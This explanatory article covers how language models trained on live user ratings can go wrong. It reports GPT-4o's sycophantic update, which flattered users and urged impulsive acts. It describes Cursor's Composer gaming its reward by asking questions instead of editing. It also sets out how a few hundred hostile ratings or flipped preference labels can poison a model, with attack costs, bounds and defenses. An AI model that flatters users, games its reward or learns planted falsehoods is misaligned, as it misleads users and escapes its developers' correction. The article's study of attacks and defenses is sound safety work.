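In offline RLHF, a company trains a model on a fixed collection of ratings. The released model then stays the same until the company updates it. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes this as the usual situation, in which a deployed model gains nothing from its users. In online RLHF, people's reactions to each version shape the next one.

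Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has published two of the clearest accounts of a product that learns from live feedback. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, described a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of its reward, a suggestion scores 0.75 if the user accepts it and −0.25 if the user rejects it. Showing nothing scores 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, showing a suggestion earns on average

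0.75 p − 0.25 (1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only when p is above 25%. Suppose users would accept a certain kind of suggestion 20% of the time. If one user in eight accepted everything without reading it, the measured rate would rise to 30%, and the model would learn to show that kind of suggestion to everyone.

This training method needs users' reactions to the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each version before it can train the next one. The resulting Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

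In March 2026, *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reported that Cursor had extended the approach to Composer, which carries out longer coding tasks. ChatGPT also learns from ratings, but much more slowly.

| Product | Feedback from users | Reported pace of updates |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | Suggestions accepted or rejected | 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect its data |
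| Cursor Composer | Responses to its work | A new version as often as every five hours |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down, among other signals | Five major updates in the year to May 2025 |

### When honest ratings mislead

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

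OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025) gave a fuller account. The update had combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also said that user feedback can favor agreeable answers.

OpenAI called this an early assessment. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, so the incident does not show how much the ratings contributed. The incident is still good evidence that ratings can make a deployed model worse, even without an adversary. Users may give a thumbs-up to an answer they like at the time, even if it doesn't help them.

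Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, studied a similar problem in simulation. Small language models worked on 30 tasks a day and trained each night on the attempts that a judge accepted as successful. One judge, a separate model that read the simulated users' reactions, classified polite remarks about failures as approval. Three of the five runs that used this judge collapsed after the first night of training.

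A revised judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five runs stayed close to the results of training on true outcomes. By day 60, performance had fallen to the level of a model that judged its own work. The accepted examples were still mostly correct, but there were too few of them.

Users' reactions cannot give a judge information that the users lack. In another of Kongsilp's tests, the simulated customers could not see whether the model had completed their request. The judge interpreted their reactions correctly, but 80% of the examples it accepted were failures for which the customers had thanked the model.

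### What a few hundred hostile ratings can do

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one ordinary user could change a model's answers to everyone else. The adversary can write prompts and rate the answers but cannot edit the answers or the training data, so they can reward only falsehoods the model itself produced.

The main experiments used a freely available model with 7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In the standard test, 200 of the 2,000 ratings were hostile and the rest came from an ordinary dataset. After training, the researchers asked the model new questions on the same topics. The table shows how often it gave the adversary's answer.

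| False content | Choosing between two answers | Answering freely |
|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | 65% | Returned to its usual answers |
| False financial news | 81% | Returned to its usual answers |
| An insecure way of writing code | 53% | 60% |

Before training, the model chose the false answer 5% of the time for the animal and 34% of the time for the news. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed after the attack.

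Adding honest ratings gave little protection. With 100 hostile ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. In the detector that Kloft and Laskov studied, honest data pulled the average back toward its correct value. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ordinary ratings do little to correct the language model because they push it in unrelated directions.

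The attack was much less effective on free answers. For the animal and the news, it failed even with 2,000 hostile ratings out of 5,000. In a preliminary test with 5,000 hostile ratings out of 10,000, the model gave false answers 16% of the time. A few hundred ratings were enough to shift the model's choice between two statements or encourage a bad coding habit, but not to make it state an invented fact in a free answer.

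The attack had a far smaller effect when Hillel and colleagues trained with DPO instead of KTO (11% for choices and 5% for free answers), although they call these results comparable to the main ones. They did not attack a commercial product, and companies may have safeguards that the simulation lacked. They contacted major providers about the weakness.

### How many labels an adversary must alter

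*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, May 2026) proves limits on an adversary who reverses people's recorded choices before a single round of DPO training. The proofs cover log-linear models, in which a weighted sum of known features determines how likely each answer is. In these models, reversing one choice changes the direction of training by the same amount whatever the model's current settings.

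Suppose a model already has the settings the adversary wants. Training on the honest data would pull it away from them with some strength G. To keep it there, the adversary has to reverse enough choices to cancel this pull, apart from a small tolerance ε. One reversal changes the pull by at most 2β, where β is a training setting chosen by the designer. The adversary therefore needs at least

(G − ε) / (2β)

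reversals. With G at 40, β at 0.1 and no tolerance, this comes to 200.

The minimum rises if the reversals push in different directions. Yang and colleagues prove that no attack with K reversals can succeed if

(G − ε)² > B² (K + μ K (K − 1))

Here B is the largest effect of any one reversal, and μ, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the two most similar effects align. In the same example, with B at 0.2, the minimum is 200 reversals if μ is 1, 628 if μ is 0.1, and 40,000 if μ is 0. An adversary who meets the minimum may still fail, because the available reversals may not add up to what the adversary needs.

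The formula also suggests that doubling the honest data that bears on the adversary's goal would roughly double the minimum, because G adds up the pull of all the comparisons. Comparisons on unrelated topics would add little, which fits the weak effect of dilution in *LLM Hypnosis*, although that study used a more complex kind of model.

An adversary who can only add new comparisons faces a similar obstacle. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) derives bounds on how many comparisons the adversary must add. According to Yang and colleagues' summary, this number grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset.

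An attacker may still need to alter only a small share of the preference data. *SAFER* (2025) cites two studies from 2024 in which altering 0.3% to 0.5% was enough to manipulate a language model. Yang and colleagues ran much smaller tests. In one, they chose a target they knew they could reach by reversing seven of 50 real comparisons, then reversed those seven. The trained model was about 19 times closer to that target than to the model trained on honest data.

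### Limiting and filtering raters

Most of the published evidence on defenses comes from proofs and simulations. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, proved that one dishonest rater can make an existing method's results almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. But with k raters, a method that never rewards dishonesty can do k times worse than the best possible result.

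One proposed compromise is to estimate separately how much each rater values each feature of an answer, then take the median estimate for each feature. If five raters' estimates are 1, 2, 2, 3 and 100, the average is 21.6 but the median is 2. Under certain conditions, raters can gain little by lying, and the results approach the best possible as the numbers of raters and ratings grow.

The method needs many ratings from each person. In the proven bound, if the number of raters doubles, each must give about four times as many ratings to keep one part of the error from growing. That many ratings would be hard to collect from chatbot users who leave only an occasional thumbs-up. The median also gives no protection if one person controls most of the accounts.

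Evidence on filtering raters comes from Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks models by having people vote between answers from two unnamed models. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) simulated attacks on the ranking using 1.7 million past votes. In these simulations, moving one of the top five models by one place took between 163 and 3,125 hostile votes. The site's operators knew of no real attempt.

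The adversary needed only 696 votes to raise the second-ranked model to first place, but had to visit the voting page about 45,000 times because the model did not appear on every visit. If the site allowed 100 visits per account, the adversary would need 450 accounts. Requiring a login makes each account more expensive. The researchers estimated that an attack would cost about $440 if the site had no defenses.

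They also tested a filter for unusual voting patterns. It caught adversaries who voted at random on models they did not care about, but not those who copied the public ranking. Publishing a slightly altered ranking exposed the copying but gave everyone a less accurate ranking. The researchers concluded that such measures can make manipulation much more expensive but cannot prevent it.

A company can also filter the ratings themselves. In October 2026, Yang, Xu and Lai, in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, proposed removing the K comparisons whose reversal would affect training most, whether or not anyone has altered them. K is an assumed cap on the number of reversals, much like a corruption budget. If N is the number of comparisons and δ is the largest effect among those that remain, the surviving reversals can shift the average direction of training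 by at most

K δ / (N − K)

Removing honest comparisons also introduces error. In tests with 30% of 160,000 comparisons reversed, the defense reduced the distance between the trained model and an honestly trained one from 0.155 to 0.018 when the adversary had reversed the most influential comparisons. Against an adversary with a specific target, adding the defense to a standard penalty for large changes reduced the distance by only 9%. When fewer comparisons were reversed, the defense could do more harm than the attack.

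### Testing releases and rolling back

OpenAI tested its April 2025 update before release but did not catch the model's flattery. Standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. The trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that had helped train the update. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. It has since promised to add such a test and to let behavior problems block a release.

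Cursor tests every new version of Composer before release and monitors it afterward. Jackson and colleagues describe two faults they found and corrected in the reward. Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so training favored invalid commands on tasks where Composer would probably fail. Cursor now counts these examples as failures. In the other case, monitoring showed that Composer was making fewer edits. It was asking more and more questions instead of making risky edits, because it lost no reward for code it had not written.

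These examples show that a company can catch a broad change in behavior even when it updates a model several times a day. Jackson and colleagues report no test with deliberately false feedback. A narrow change would be harder to find, since the attack in *LLM Hypnosis* left general test scores almost unchanged. To detect it, a company would have to test the model on the topic the adversary had chosen.

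Rolling back has worked on a live product. After GPT-4o began flattering users, OpenAI changed its standing instructions on April 27, two days after completing the release, and began restoring the previous version the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours. The flattery was easy to notice because it affected so many conversations, but a false claim about one obscure subject might go unnoticed for months.

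Frequent updates make a problem discovered late harder to fix. At one version every five hours, a company that found a problem after a week would have more than 30 later versions to check or discard. It would also have to find the false ratings and remove them from its stored data, or the next round of training could bring the problem back.
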